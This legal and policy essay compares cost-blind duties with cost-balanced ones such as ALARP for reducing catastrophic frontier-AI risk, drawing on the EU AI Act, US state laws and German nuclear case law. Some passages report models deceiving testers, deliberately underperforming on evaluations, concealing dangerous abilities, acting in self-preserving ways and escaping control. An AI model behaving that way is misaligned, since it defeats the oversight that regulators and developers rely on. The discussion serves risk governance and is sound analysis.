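# Cost-blind and cost-balanced duties to reduce catastrophic risk from frontier AI

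## The two duties, and what frontier AI rules now require

Safety law usually requires operators to reduce risk rather than eliminate it, but statutes differ on how far they must go. Some require operators to reduce risk as far as possible, whatever the cost. Others allow them to omit a precaution if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Mine owners, chemical companies and medical device makers have worked under such duties for decades, and legislators in Europe and the United States have recently had to choose a wording for frontier AI developers.

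Frontier AI means today's most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models on very large datasets, and most progress has come from using more computing power to train them. *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a briefing for state legislators from the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, describes frontier models as roughly those that took the most computation to train at any given time. Many of them also run as agents that plan, work through multi-step tasks, act on the web and hand jobs to other agents, with little human oversight.

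Two hazards from frontier AI could, at the extreme, end in human extinction. In an engineered pandemic, someone uses a model to help design or produce a pathogen that spreads further or kills more people than natural diseases do. In a loss of control, AI systems act in harmful ways and the people responsible for them cannot stop or correct them. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, researchers have found that advanced AI can help with making biological and chemical weapons, and have found evidence of deceptive and self-preserving behaviour in models. In May 2025 the committee still described the risks of frontier models as "speculative and remote", with consequences that might be "catastrophic or even existential". It called the difficulty an "evidence dilemma", a term from an international panel of scientists. Precautions based on thin evidence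 may turn out useless, while waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared. Any duty to reduce these risks faces this problem, since there is no record of past human extinctions from which to estimate how likely one is.

Developers already test models for dangerous abilities, train them to refuse certain requests and guard them against theft. The risk that remains after all such safeguards is called residual risk, and the two duties differ in how much of it a developer may leave.

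### One safeguard under two duties

Suppose a developer is about to release a new model, and its safety team proposes one more safeguard. The safeguard would cost $1 billion and lower the chance that the model contributes to a catastrophe by one in a million. Does the developer have to adopt it?

Under a cost-blind duty to reduce risk, a developer cannot leave out a measure because it is expensive. The developer would therefore have to add the safeguard even if it cost $100 billion instead of $1 billion. It could still argue that its engineers cannot build the safeguard, or that the safeguard would not lower the risk.

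Under a cost-balanced duty, the developer may weigh the cost of a safeguard against the risk it removes. Whether the developer must adopt the safeguard then depends on the value placed on removing a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, and on how far the cost must exceed that value before the developer may refuse. Under a plain balance, the developer could refuse if the cost were even a dollar higher. The British version, ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), favours safety much more strongly.

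British law includes both duties. A Ministry of Defence (2019) presentation on ALARP ranks three levels of legal requirement. The strictest are absolute duties, where a statute orders or forbids something outright. Next is a duty to do what is "practicable", which covers every measure that current knowledge and invention make possible, however much time or money it takes. The least strict is a duty to do what is "reasonably practicable". A duty to do what is practicable is therefore cost-blind but not absolute. If a model caused a catastrophe that no known safeguard could have prevented, its developer would have broken an absolute duty to prevent catastrophes but not a duty to do everything practicable.

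EU product safety law usually expresses a cost-blind duty with the phrase "as far as possible". The phrase is ambiguous, and *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) traces its strict reading to a dispute over medical devices. The international standard for managing the risks of such devices had treated the phrase as roughly equivalent to ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), which allows costs to be weighed against benefits. The European Commission objected in 2010, and its work with the standards body led to a clarification for Europe that manufacturers had to reduce all risks as far as possible "without there being room for economic considerations".

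### ALARP and the three bands of risk

ALARP takes its meaning from a coal mine case. As CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017) summarises it, the Coal Mines Act 1911 required a mine owner to secure the roof and sides of every travelling road (an underground passage that miners use to reach their work). An owner who failed could escape civil liability only by proving that it was not "reasonably practicable" to avoid or prevent the breach. A widow brought *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal had to decide what "reasonably practicable" meant.

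The court held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the quantum of risk against the sacrifice involved in averting it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner meets the burden only by showing a gross disproportion between them, with the risk insignificant in relation to the sacrifice. According to the passage quoted in *ALARP* (Bampton, 2025), the owner must weigh them before the accident. An AI developer under the same rule could not wait until after a disaster to commission a study showing that the missing safeguard had been too expensive.

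*ALARP "at a glance"*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), told HSE inspectors to presume that the duty holder would adopt the measure. Strictly, then, the duty holder adopts every measure except those whose costs are grossly disproportionate to their benefits, rather than balancing the two. HSE gave two deliberately easy examples. Spending £1 million to spare five staff bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate.

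The test has a simple form in symbols. Let *C* be the cost of a measure, *B* the money value of the risk it removes, and *D* the disproportion factor, the number by which cost must exceed that value before the duty holder may refuse. Refusal is lawful only if

*C* > *D* × *B*.

HSE's rules of thumb put *D* as high as 10 for serious risks to the public. With *D* at 10, the developer in the example could refuse the $1 billion safeguard only if the one-in-a-million reduction in risk were worth less than $100 million. Under plain balancing, where *D* is 1, it could refuse if the reduction were worth less than $1 billion.

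Most workplaces never need to do this calculation. Inspectors compare the employer's precautions with recognised good practice, the standards that HSE has judged to satisfy the law. A new technology may have no such standards. The duty holder must then follow whatever good practice does apply, look for further ways to reduce the risk, and compare risk with sacrifice from first principles. The presumption is still that it will adopt the further measures. Frontier AI looks like such a case, so this comparison would be central to an ALARP duty on AI developers.

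ALARP also covers only part of the range of risks. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sorts risks into three bands. An activity in the top, "unacceptable" band may not continue, whatever its benefits, unless the risk can be reduced or there are exceptional reasons to allow the activity. In the middle, "tolerable" band, people accept a risk for its benefits, provided it is kept as low as reasonably practicable. In the bottom, "broadly acceptable" band, inspectors would not usually press for further reductions, although the legal duty to take reasonably practicable measures still applies.

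HSE attached figures to the boundaries. For a worker, a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year is unacceptable. For a member of the public who bears a risk "in the wider interest of society", the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year. Below 1 in a million a year, the risk is broadly acceptable for both. For a single major industrial site, HSE proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE called all of these figures guidelines and admitted that the limits for individuals "rarely bite". In construction, for instance, the death rate in 1999/2000 was about 1 in 21,000.

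The top boundary is a tolerability limit, a level of risk above which an activity must stop, whatever the cost. So the British scheme is cost-blind at the top, although ALARP is its best-known part. HSE said it did not rely on balancing alone because balancing puts no upper bound on risk, and society regards some risks as unacceptable because harm is too likely or because the consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood". HSE (2025) has since begun to review its guidelines for inspectors, but does not intend to change the principles of the three bands.

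The yearly limits do not apply well to extinction. If an event would kill everyone, each person's chance of dying in it equals the chance of the event itself, so a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of extinction is exactly at the limit for a member of the public. The limit for an accident with 50 deaths is 1 in 5,000. Applying both limits would mean tolerating a yearly chance of extinction half as high as that of an accident that kills 50 people, which HSE can hardly have intended. HSE derived the 50-death figure from the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable, and warned that the figure might not suit even a dam burst.

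### Three things called "cost"

The $1 billion in the example is a financial cost, but a developer that calls a safeguard too costly may mean something other than money. The two duties treat these meanings differently.

Precautions most obviously take the developer's money and time, including salaries, computing power and months of extra testing. They can also make the model less useful. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous pathogens may stop a vaccine researcher from getting answers, and that loss would remain even if the filter were free. Fraser and Bello y Villarino compare this to speed limits. Driving at 5 km per hour would prevent a great many accidents, but it would also remove most of the point of having cars. Finally, a careful developer may fall behind less careful rivals that release their models while it is still testing. Fraser and Bello y Villarino point to Google,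 which in early 2023 set out to "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it would accept so that OpenAI would not outcompete it.

Under a cost-blind duty, a developer cannot cite money or time as a reason for not reducing a risk. Whether it can cite lost usefulness depends on how the duty is drafted. The EU's medical devices regulation requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". A manufacturer therefore does not have to limit a surgeon's electrical cutting tool to a power too low to cut, even though that would be safer. The European Commission copied much of the regulation's language when it drafted the AI Act but left out this qualification. Fraser and Bello y Villarino infer that the Commission wanted to rule out lost usefulness as an excuse too.

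Losing ground to rivals is harder to classify because it can involve both lost revenue and increased risk. A cost-blind duty disregards the lost revenue, as it does other financial costs. But the developer may also argue that its delay makes the world less safe because users will turn to a rival's more dangerous model. This argument concerns a risk-risk trade-off, in which reducing one risk raises another, so a rule that excludes financial costs does not resolve it. The outcome depends on whose risk the duty covers. If the developer has to reduce only the risk from its own model, the danger from a rival's model is not part of the comparison.

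ALARP lets the duty holder count the money and time a measure takes, as *Edwards* requires, but under conditions. Some of these appear in UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views from the files of the British pipeline operators' association. The duty holder may count installation, operation, training and extra maintenance, but must subtract any savings from the measure. It may also count production that is permanently lost, but little more than the interest on production that is only postponed, because oil left in the field during repairs is still there afterwards. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that delayed a release by three months could not count three months' revenue as a cost if most of that revenue would arrive later anyway.

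Lost usefulness counts only indirectly in this calculation. Under the checklist, a duty holder may count continuing losses of production but not costs that fall on other people, including members of the public. The developer could therefore count the revenue it loses when the vaccine scientist cancels a subscription, but not the research that the scientist fails to do. Negligence law is broader, since a court deciding whether someone took reasonable care may consider how the precaution would affect the usefulness of the activity. A developer that wanted its model's public benefits to be counted would have a stronger argument in a negligence case than under HSE's draft.

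UKOPA does not directly address business that a company loses to rivals by adopting a safeguard. The checklist includes market share, along with reputation and share price, but as something a company could lose after a major accident, and HSE would not require a company to consider it. A developer might try to count customers lost to a faster competitor as continuing losses of production. The draft neither allows nor forbids this, and for AI developers in a race, those lost customers could be the largest cost of a safeguard.

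### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union came close to a cost-blind duty for some AI, but not specifically for frontier models. Article 9 of the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have required providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible through adequate design and development". The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, wanted to limit the article to risks that providers could "reasonably" mitigate. The European Parliament proposed "as far as technically feasible" and wanted providers to weigh risk measures against the system's benefits.

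The current text, which appears in the European Commission's *Article 9*, combines the two duties. Providers must eliminate or reduce the risks they have identified "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development. Read alone, that is close to the British "practicable", because feasibility is an engineering question and the clause makes no exception for expense. But another paragraph limits the whole article to risks that the provider may "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate, and another calls for "an appropriate balance" in carrying out the measures. The text omits Parliament's clause on weighing benefits. Fraser and Bello y Villarino, writing before the text was final, expected that "technically feasible" could be applied only with help from other, more flexible provisions, and suggested ALARP as a compromise. Lawyers still disagree about whether a provider may use cost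 as a defence.

Article 9 also requires the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, to be acceptable. A provider that has done everything technically feasible can still fail this second test, so the article works partly as a limit on risk, though not a numerical one, and partly as a duty to keep reducing it.

This argument mostly doesn't affect frontier developers, because Article 9 covers only "high-risk AI systems", which are systems for particular sensitive uses such as hiring, education, policing and access to public services. A recruitment tool that runs on a frontier model can be a high-risk system, and its provider would then be responsible for the tool, but the underlying model falls under a different chapter. Even for high-risk systems, implementation is behind schedule. In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended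 the Act in July 2026, legislators acknowledged that delays to technical standards and national oversight had made compliance more burdensome than they expected.

Frontier developers fall under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The definition on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page includes actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security or society as a whole, where that harm can spread at scale. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider of a qualifying model must evaluate it, deal with systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure.

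Under the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, providers must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". This duty is not qualified by "as far as possible" or "reasonably practicable", and the phrase "state of the art" applies only to the protocols and tools for testing the model. Because the text does not specify how much mitigation is required, a developer that reduced a risk slightly and one that spent all its money on reducing the same risk could both claim to have mitigated it.

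The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drew up and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies the missing detail. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, CSET (2025), describe its safety chapter as a cycle. Providers identify a model's systemic risks, which must always include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. They estimate how likely and how severe each risk is, then compare the estimates with risk tiers they set in advance. If any risk is above the acceptable level, they add safeguards and repeat the cycle. Providers are supposed to delay release until every systemic risk is acceptable.

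The providers themselves decide how much risk is acceptable. Fixing the tiers in advance keeps a company from loosening them just before a launch, but the company can still choose loose ones at the start. CSET saw reason to worry about this because earlier reviews of AI companies had found that almost none had defined acceptable risk levels.

If a model is already within the developer's own acceptable level of risk, the Code's process, as CSET describes it, gives no clear ground for insisting on the $1 billion safeguard, or even a much cheaper one. If the model is above that level, the developer must reduce the risk or hold back the release, whatever the expense. The arrangement is a little like HSE's three bands, but with almost no middle band, and the company sets the upper limit instead of the regulator.

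Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission presents it as guidance that adds no obligations to those in the Act and gives signatories a simpler way to show that they comply. A developer that refuses to sign, as Meta said it would, is still bound by the Act. *Article 55* requires a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these obligations with fines, though models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission therefore has to decide what counts as adequate mitigation, and the wording of Article 55 leaves it room to favour either duty.

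### What the American states require

California came closest to imposing a general duty of care. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take "reasonable care" to prevent those models from posing unreasonable risks of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

"Reasonable care" is the standard used in negligence law, and it would have made SB 1047's duty cost-balanced. Fraser and Bello y Villarino list four things that common-law courts consider: how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, what the precaution costs, and how it affects the usefulness of the activity. Courts seldom put numbers on these, and mainly try to avoid an obvious disproportion between precaution and risk in either direction. This is less demanding for developers than ALARP, under which a precaution is presumed necessary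 unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. A developer that refused the $1 billion safeguard because it cost three times what the reduction in risk was worth might well have satisfied SB 1047, but it would have breached an ALARP duty with a disproportion factor of 10.

The state laws that followed rely on disclosure. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) summarises the main requirements in California and New York. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require safety frameworks, and incident reports within 72 hours, from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027,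 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

None of these requirements sets how much risk may remain or how much a developer must spend to remove it. The developer in the example could reject the $1 billion safeguard and still meet every requirement by publishing a framework that never mentions the safeguard, reporting its incidents on time and admitting the auditors.

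## The case for a duty that cost cannot defeat

Balancing cost against risk is less trustworthy for frontier AI than for coal mining, because nobody could recover from the worst outcome, the company that estimates the risk profits from a low estimate, and the people in danger include everyone alive. A cost-blind duty can look extravagant, since a developer that has to spend $1 billion on one safeguard cannot spend that money on other dangers, but a blunt rule may also influence companies in a way that weighing costs and risks does not.

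### Extinction leaves nothing to learn from

Cost-balanced duties depend heavily on past accidents. An employer weighing a precaution needs to know how often the accident happens and how much the precaution helps, and most of that knowledge comes from earlier accidents. If the employer guesses badly, someone gets hurt, a court or inspector examines the guess, and the next employer makes a better one.

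*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, compared AI with other high-risk sectors and found that governments often set risk thresholds surprisingly late, after a disaster had drawn attention to the danger. The United States introduced safety procedures for federally owned dams in 1978, after several major failures that decade, including the Teton Dam in 1976. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer point out that manufacturers mass-produced cars for more than fifty years before anyone invented the three-point seat belt. The three wrote in their own names for a series run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of very advanced AI. In their view, society could survive the delay, terrible as it was, because car crashes do not end civilisation, but the worst accident in frontier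 AI could.

A mistake in balancing the risk of extinction might therefore not come to light in time to be corrected. A cost-blind duty is less exposed to such mistakes because the developer needs to know only that a safeguard lowers the chance of catastrophe, whereas under ALARP it must also estimate by how much. Engineers can often tell the direction of an effect without knowing its size. A second lock on the computers that store a model makes theft harder, even if nobody can say whether it would stop one thief in ten or one in ten thousand.

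Compensation also fails to justify balancing when the harm is too large to pay for, or when it is extinction and nobody is left to pay or be paid. Economists often defend balancing on the ground that the people who gain from an activity could compensate those it harms and still come out ahead. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, compare frontier AI with nuclear power, where the damage from an accident could exceed any industry's ability to pay. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for a nuclear accident at the most insurance the industry can obtain but, as Kierans and colleagues point out, the cap does not limit the harm itself.

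The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has turned concerns like these into two principles for regulators. Under the first, from *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006), regulators who do not know how large or how likely an irreversible harm is should buy an "option" to prevent it later. In finance, an option is a right, bought now, to make a trade later. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot recall them. If it keeps them private for a year, it loses some business but can still publish if the year's tests go well. The lost business is the price of the option, which is worth more when the developer knows little today and expects to learn a lot in the meantime.

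His other principle calls for special precautions against the worst case when an outcome could be catastrophic. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, gives three grounds for it, all of which apply to extinction from AI. First, people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value (size times probability) of a catastrophic loss. Second, politicians may delay without good reason when a precaution costs money now and its benefits lie far in the future. Third, risk, where the probabilities are known, differs from uncertainty, where they are not.

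However, neither principle amounts to a cost-blind duty. Sunstein recommends extra precautions, not every possible precaution. Keeping an option open can require giving up more than the option is worth. A year's delay, for example, achieves very little if nobody does any research during it. Likewise, the remedy for neglecting the expected value of a catastrophe is to calculate it properly, which is still a form of balancing. The two principles support weighting safety heavily, as ALARP already does, more than they support a rule that disregards cost.

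Critics can also reply that developers can learn from thefts, foiled attacks and models that deceive their testers, without waiting for an extinction. Collman and colleagues describe a similar practice in the petroleum industry, where companies often separate "known" risks, which have a mitigation plan or a manager's written acceptance, from "unknown" ones, and investigate near misses to move risks out of the unknown group.

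Investigators learn less from near misses, though, when the system under study can hide its failures. Tests show only the minimum a model can do, and a highly capable model may underperform on purpose. Collman and colleagues warn that testers may have only a short time, or none, to detect a dangerous ability before the model learns to conceal it. This reply is more convincing for loss of control than for engineered pandemics. In a pandemic plot the danger comes from a human user, and investigators could learn from a failed attempt much as they learn from near misses in other industries.

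### The developer supplies both sides of the sum

The developer would normally estimate both the cost of a safeguard and the risk it removes. It knows more about its model than anyone else, but it also has a stake in these estimates. Fraser and Bello y Villarino, who favour weighing costs, accept that commercial providers have an interest in resolving uncertainties in whatever way saves them money.

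A developer could do this without lying. Suppose the disproportion factor is 10 and the safety team's best estimate is that the $1 billion safeguard removes risk worth $400 million. Ten times $400 million is $4 billion, so the developer must adopt the safeguard. Now suppose that, after discussion with management, the team settles on a probability of catastrophe one-fifth as high. The risk removed is then worth $80 million. Ten times that is $800 million, which is less than the safeguard costs, so the developer may refuse. Competent people disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe by much more than a factor of five, so a regulator would struggle to show that the lower figure was unreasonable, let alone dishonest.

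There is some evidence that companies' existing procedures already lean this way. Collman and colleagues reviewed the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as they stood in early 2025. None stated how much residual risk the company would accept or set out a plan for quantifying its estimates. Under OpenAI's framework, dated December 2023, the company could re-examine and overrule a test that had flagged a model as dangerous, but it had no way to detect a test that had wrongly cleared one, so it reviewed only the mistakes that would delay a model.

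The three suspect that this is no coincidence, because an honest total would discourage investors and lead politicians to ask whether the companies should exist. But they can only infer the motive, since a company that did not know how to calculate its total risk would have left the same gaps. They also allow that honest mistakes and habit may be part of the explanation.

Kierans and colleagues add that competition rewards companies for putting new capabilities ahead of thorough safety work, while secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check what the companies report. They cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima accident, which found that the industry's governance encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Serious safety problems persisted even though operators followed the formal procedures. An AI developer's cost-benefit study could likewise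 look complete and still omit the most important hazard.

The obvious remedy is to have someone other than the company weigh the costs against the risks. Behrens and Özcan found that in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk and companies have to prove that they meet it. American nuclear operators must show that the chance of damage to a reactor's core is below 1 in 10,000 a year, and that the chance of a large release of radioactivity is below 1 in 1 million.

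Courts can also weigh the costs and benefits again themselves. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. In that case, weighing costs against benefits made the law stricter than the industry's usual practice.

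The tugboat court could value the lost cargo, but no court will exist after an extinction. Any check therefore has to come before release, when a regulator depends largely on the developer's own tests. A cost-blind duty simplifies that check because the developer's finances no longer matter. The regulator has to determine whether the safeguard works and whether anyone can build it, and outside engineers can help with both.

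A developer facing a $100 billion safeguard would still have a strong financial incentive to conclude that the safeguard did not work. The self-interest argument is therefore very strong against letting developers weigh costs against benefits themselves, but much weaker against giving that task to an independent regulator with its own experts and full access to the model.

### Protection for people who never agreed

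On this view, most people whom an AI catastrophe would kill have a right to protection because they receive nothing for bearing the risk, had no say in it and cannot move out of range. A company cannot escape its obligation to them by showing that protecting them would be expensive. A miner, by contrast, is paid for dangerous work and can, at least in principle, leave it. British regulators give this difference some weight by setting a risk limit ten times stricter for a member of the public than for a worker.

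Almost everything people do puts others at some risk without their consent. Drivers endanger pedestrians, and airlines endanger the people living under their routes. If nobody could impose any risk without consent, ordinary life would stop, so anyone who defends a right to protection has to explain which risks it covers. German constitutional law offers one answer, although it starts from the rights to life and health rather than from consent.

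The leading decision is the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). In 1972 the authorities granted the first construction permit for a fast breeder reactor, a type that produces plutonium, at Kalkar in North Rhine-Westphalia. A farmer who lived within a mile of the site sued. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the authorities could license a plant only if the operator took "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". A regional court doubted that such general wording was enough for so dangerous a technology, and asked the Constitutional Court whether parliament had to set more specific criteria.

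The Constitutional Court upheld the Act and compared three standards that a legislature might choose. If the law refers to generally recognised technical rules, officials need only find out what most practitioners accept, but the law then lags behind new technology. If it refers to the state of the art, it can require a precaution before most practitioners accept it, but courts have more trouble establishing the facts. The Atomic Energy Act went further by referring to existing scientific knowledge. Under a similar duty, an AI developer might have to adopt a safeguard that researchers had shown to be necessary, even if no company had used it yet.

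The court saw the open wording as an advantage because fixed technical rules would go out of date and leave people less safe, whereas a reference to current science gave fundamental rights what the court called "dynamic protection". It also held that the chance of an accident had to be as low as possible, and lower still where the consequences would be worse. Yet some residual risk was lawful, since the authorities could license a reactor without absolute certainty that it would never cause damage.

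The judgment also settled who could accept that risk. Only parliament could decide whether to allow nuclear power, because the decision had such far-reaching effects on citizens. The executive then determined how much residual risk was acceptable. Elected representatives in effect consented on behalf of citizens, since nobody could have asked each one. The company that wanted to run the reactor made neither decision, whereas AI companies set their own levels of acceptable risk under the EU's Code of Practice.

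The court later applied the same principles to a complaint about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. A German woman living in Zurich feared that the collider would create black holes that could destroy the Earth within five years. She wanted Germany to press for limiting its energy to levels that older accelerators had already used. The German Federal Constitutional Court (2010) refused to hear her complaint, but explained what the state owes its citizens when a scientific project might have such consequences.

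Current science and technology must rule out damage on an apocalyptic scale for all practical purposes. If scientists are seriously discussing a way it could happen, or cannot fully exclude one, the state must take suitable precautions, and must refrain from the dangerous activity if it is itself taking part. Purely hypothetical dangers, which current science gives no reasonable grounds to suspect, are a residual risk that all citizens have to bear. Financial cost plays no part in these tests, though the court said that duties to investigate must not place too great a burden on freedom of research.

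The woman lost because most physicists considered her scenario refuted, while the few who thought it possible claimed only that nobody had disproved it. The news report *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) described her as "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about".

Fears about AI are harder to dismiss as purely hypothetical because, as Collman and colleagues note, leading developers themselves talk about human extinction, despite heavy disagreement over when particular disasters are likely. A German citizen who sued over frontier AI might still lose. The duty binds the state, not the developer, and the German Federal Constitutional Court finds a breach only if the state has done nothing or its measures are plainly inadequate. The court also leaves scientific disputes to the executive.

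Builders finished the Kalkar reactor in 1985, according to *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*, a German history of the project. But the party governing North Rhine-Westphalia had turned against nuclear power, and the plant never received its operating permit. The demanding legal standard had not prevented the reactor's construction, but a change in politics kept it from opening and ended the project in March 1991.

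Something similar happened to the rest of the industry after Fukushima, as the legal scholar Jens Kersten describes in *A Farewell to Residual Risk* (2012). In August 2011, parliament closed eight nuclear plants and gave the others closing dates that ran to the end of 2022. An ethics commission had advised that the risks were the same as before, but that more people now recognised them as real. Parliament also considered how the exit would affect the country's energy policy. Kersten finds it paradoxical that Germany treated nuclear power as too dangerous to keep but acceptable for another ten years. The licensing standard did not mention cost, but parliament considered something very like cost when it chose the timetable.

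It also took an accident abroad to prompt the reassessment. In a passage that Kersten quotes, the Kalkar judges had already described knowledge from experience as approximate and open to correction by every new experience. So the German approach protects people who never agreed to a risk without banning every risk, but it relies on experience to correct decisions about which risks to accept, and with extinction that correction would come too late.

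### The force of a plain rule

Even Fraser and Bello y Villarino, who consider "as far as possible" unworkable as a legal test, credit the phrase with "symbolic force". It signals to companies that European regulators will not tolerate reckless operators, and might discourage them from choosing the cheaper option whenever they are in doubt.

The signal could matter most inside the company. Under a cost-balanced duty, an engineer who proposes the $1 billion safeguard has to defend an estimate of its benefit against colleagues in finance who have much firmer figures for its cost. Under a cost-blind duty, the engineer only has to show that the safeguard would work, and the finance colleagues, most of whom are not engineers, would have to dispute the engineering to oppose it.

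A rule in legislation is also harder to abandon than a company's promise. A company can revise its own policy whenever it likes, while a legislature has to repeal a statute in public, and usually slowly. An earlier version of Anthropic's framework, for example, committed the company to plan its finances so it could afford to pause training if necessary. Collman and colleagues found that the March 2025 version no longer contained this commitment, though Anthropic still promised to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The difficulty of repeal helps counter the temptation Sunstein identifies to put off precautions whose costs come long before their benefits.

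Strong wording does little, however, if regulators don't enforce it. Once a regulator has let a few developers omit expensive safeguards, the others will work out the real standard and ignore the official one. A defender of the strict duty can answer that regulators should therefore enforce the rule, and that a simple rule is easier to enforce than a complicated one. That may be true, but only if officials are willing to insist on the $100 billion safeguard as well as the cheap ones. ALARP presumes that companies will adopt a precaution, so it could also send a fairly strong signal if regulators enforced it. Signalling is, on its own, the weakest reason for ignoring cost, and it adds most where the other arguments already justify a strict duty.

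### Whether "as far as possible" means a ban

A model cannot escape human control or help anyone make a pathogen if its developer never builds it. A duty to reduce those risks as far as possible might therefore seem to forbid frontier AI altogether.

The disagreement is about which options count as open to the developer. Let *A* be the set of those options, and let *r*(*a*) be the catastrophic risk from the developer's own model under option *a*. The duty requires the developer to choose the option in *A* with the smallest *r*(*a*). If *A* includes not building the model, the risk under that option is zero, so the developer must choose it, however small the risk of the alternatives. If *A* contains only different ways of building the model, the developer must choose the safest of them.

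The narrower reading must also limit *A* to models that still perform their function. Otherwise the duty could amount to a ban, because the safest chatbot may be one that refuses every question. EU law sets this limit for medical devices by protecting the balance of benefit and risk, but the function of a general-purpose model is much harder to define. If a developer removed all knowledge of biology from its model, the model could still write code and translate letters. A strict regulator might conclude that it was still a general-purpose model and that the developer therefore had to remove the biology, whatever the loss to medical research.

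The wording of a duty can help decide between the readings. A person who promises to drive as safely as possible has not promised to stay at home, because the promise assumes that they will drive. Similarly, a duty to "develop models as safely as possible" assumes that development will go ahead. A duty to "reduce catastrophic risk as far as possible" mentions no activity, so it is easier to read as a ban on development.

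The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act fits the narrower reading much better. In the draft of Article 9 that Fraser and Bello y Villarino reproduce, providers that had reduced risks through design then had to control the risks that "cannot be eliminated" and tell users about any remaining risk. If not building the system had counted as a way to eliminate risk, every risk could have been eliminated, leaving none to control and no users to tell. The proposal also had a separate list of prohibited AI systems, which was the obvious place for any ban the drafters wanted.

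The Kalkar judgment supports the same conclusion. The German Federal Constitutional Court required the probability of an accident to be as low as possible, but it set that standard for officials deciding whether to license a reactor. Parliament had already decided to promote nuclear energy, and the judges did not treat not building the reactor as a precaution that the operator had failed to take.

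Some people would welcome the stricter result. Collman and colleagues believe that extinction-scale disasters are very likely if frontier research continues. They do not expect engineers at AI companies to find adequate protection against a misaligned superintelligence, an AI that is far more capable than humans and has goals that conflict with ours. Their standard is to prevent every such disaster, everywhere and indefinitely. They also want auditors and regulators to have the power to halt dangerous research.

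But their argument for stopping rests on a cost-balanced test, under which they would halt any approach whose estimated risk exceeds its expected benefits. They expect frontier AI to fail this test because they think the risk is enormous. Someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a trillion could accept the same test and let the work continue. A cost-blind duty, read literally, would require even that person to stop, because the risk is still above zero.

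Lawmakers who want a cost-blind duty without a ban should therefore say that the duty applies to the design, training and release of models, and say which uses a developer must preserve. If they want a ban, they would do better to write one explicitly, because a court would probably try to avoid reading one into the words "as far as possible".

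## The case for weighing cost, with a heavy weight on safety

Even a cost-blind duty that permits frontier AI leaves the developer to decide when a model is safe enough to release. Supporters of weighing cost argue that developers always stop adding safeguards at some point, usually with the expense in mind, and that the law should make them defend that decision openly. They would still give safety much more weight than cost, as ALARP does.

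### Every developer stops somewhere

Fraser and Bello y Villarino developed this argument against the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. They were writing about high-risk systems such as hiring tools, and mostly about harm to fundamental rights, so they did not have extinction in mind. But most of their reasoning concerns the form of the duty and applies to any risk that a developer can reduce but not eliminate.

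The case for weighing cost begins with the observation that a developer can always add one more safety measure. AI systems behave in ways that nobody predicted, so testers never run out of things to look for. A team that has tested a model for one month could test it for two. It could hire a second outside group to attack the model's filters, and then a third. Each step would probably lower the risk a little, and a duty to reduce risk as far as possible gives the developer no reason to stop.

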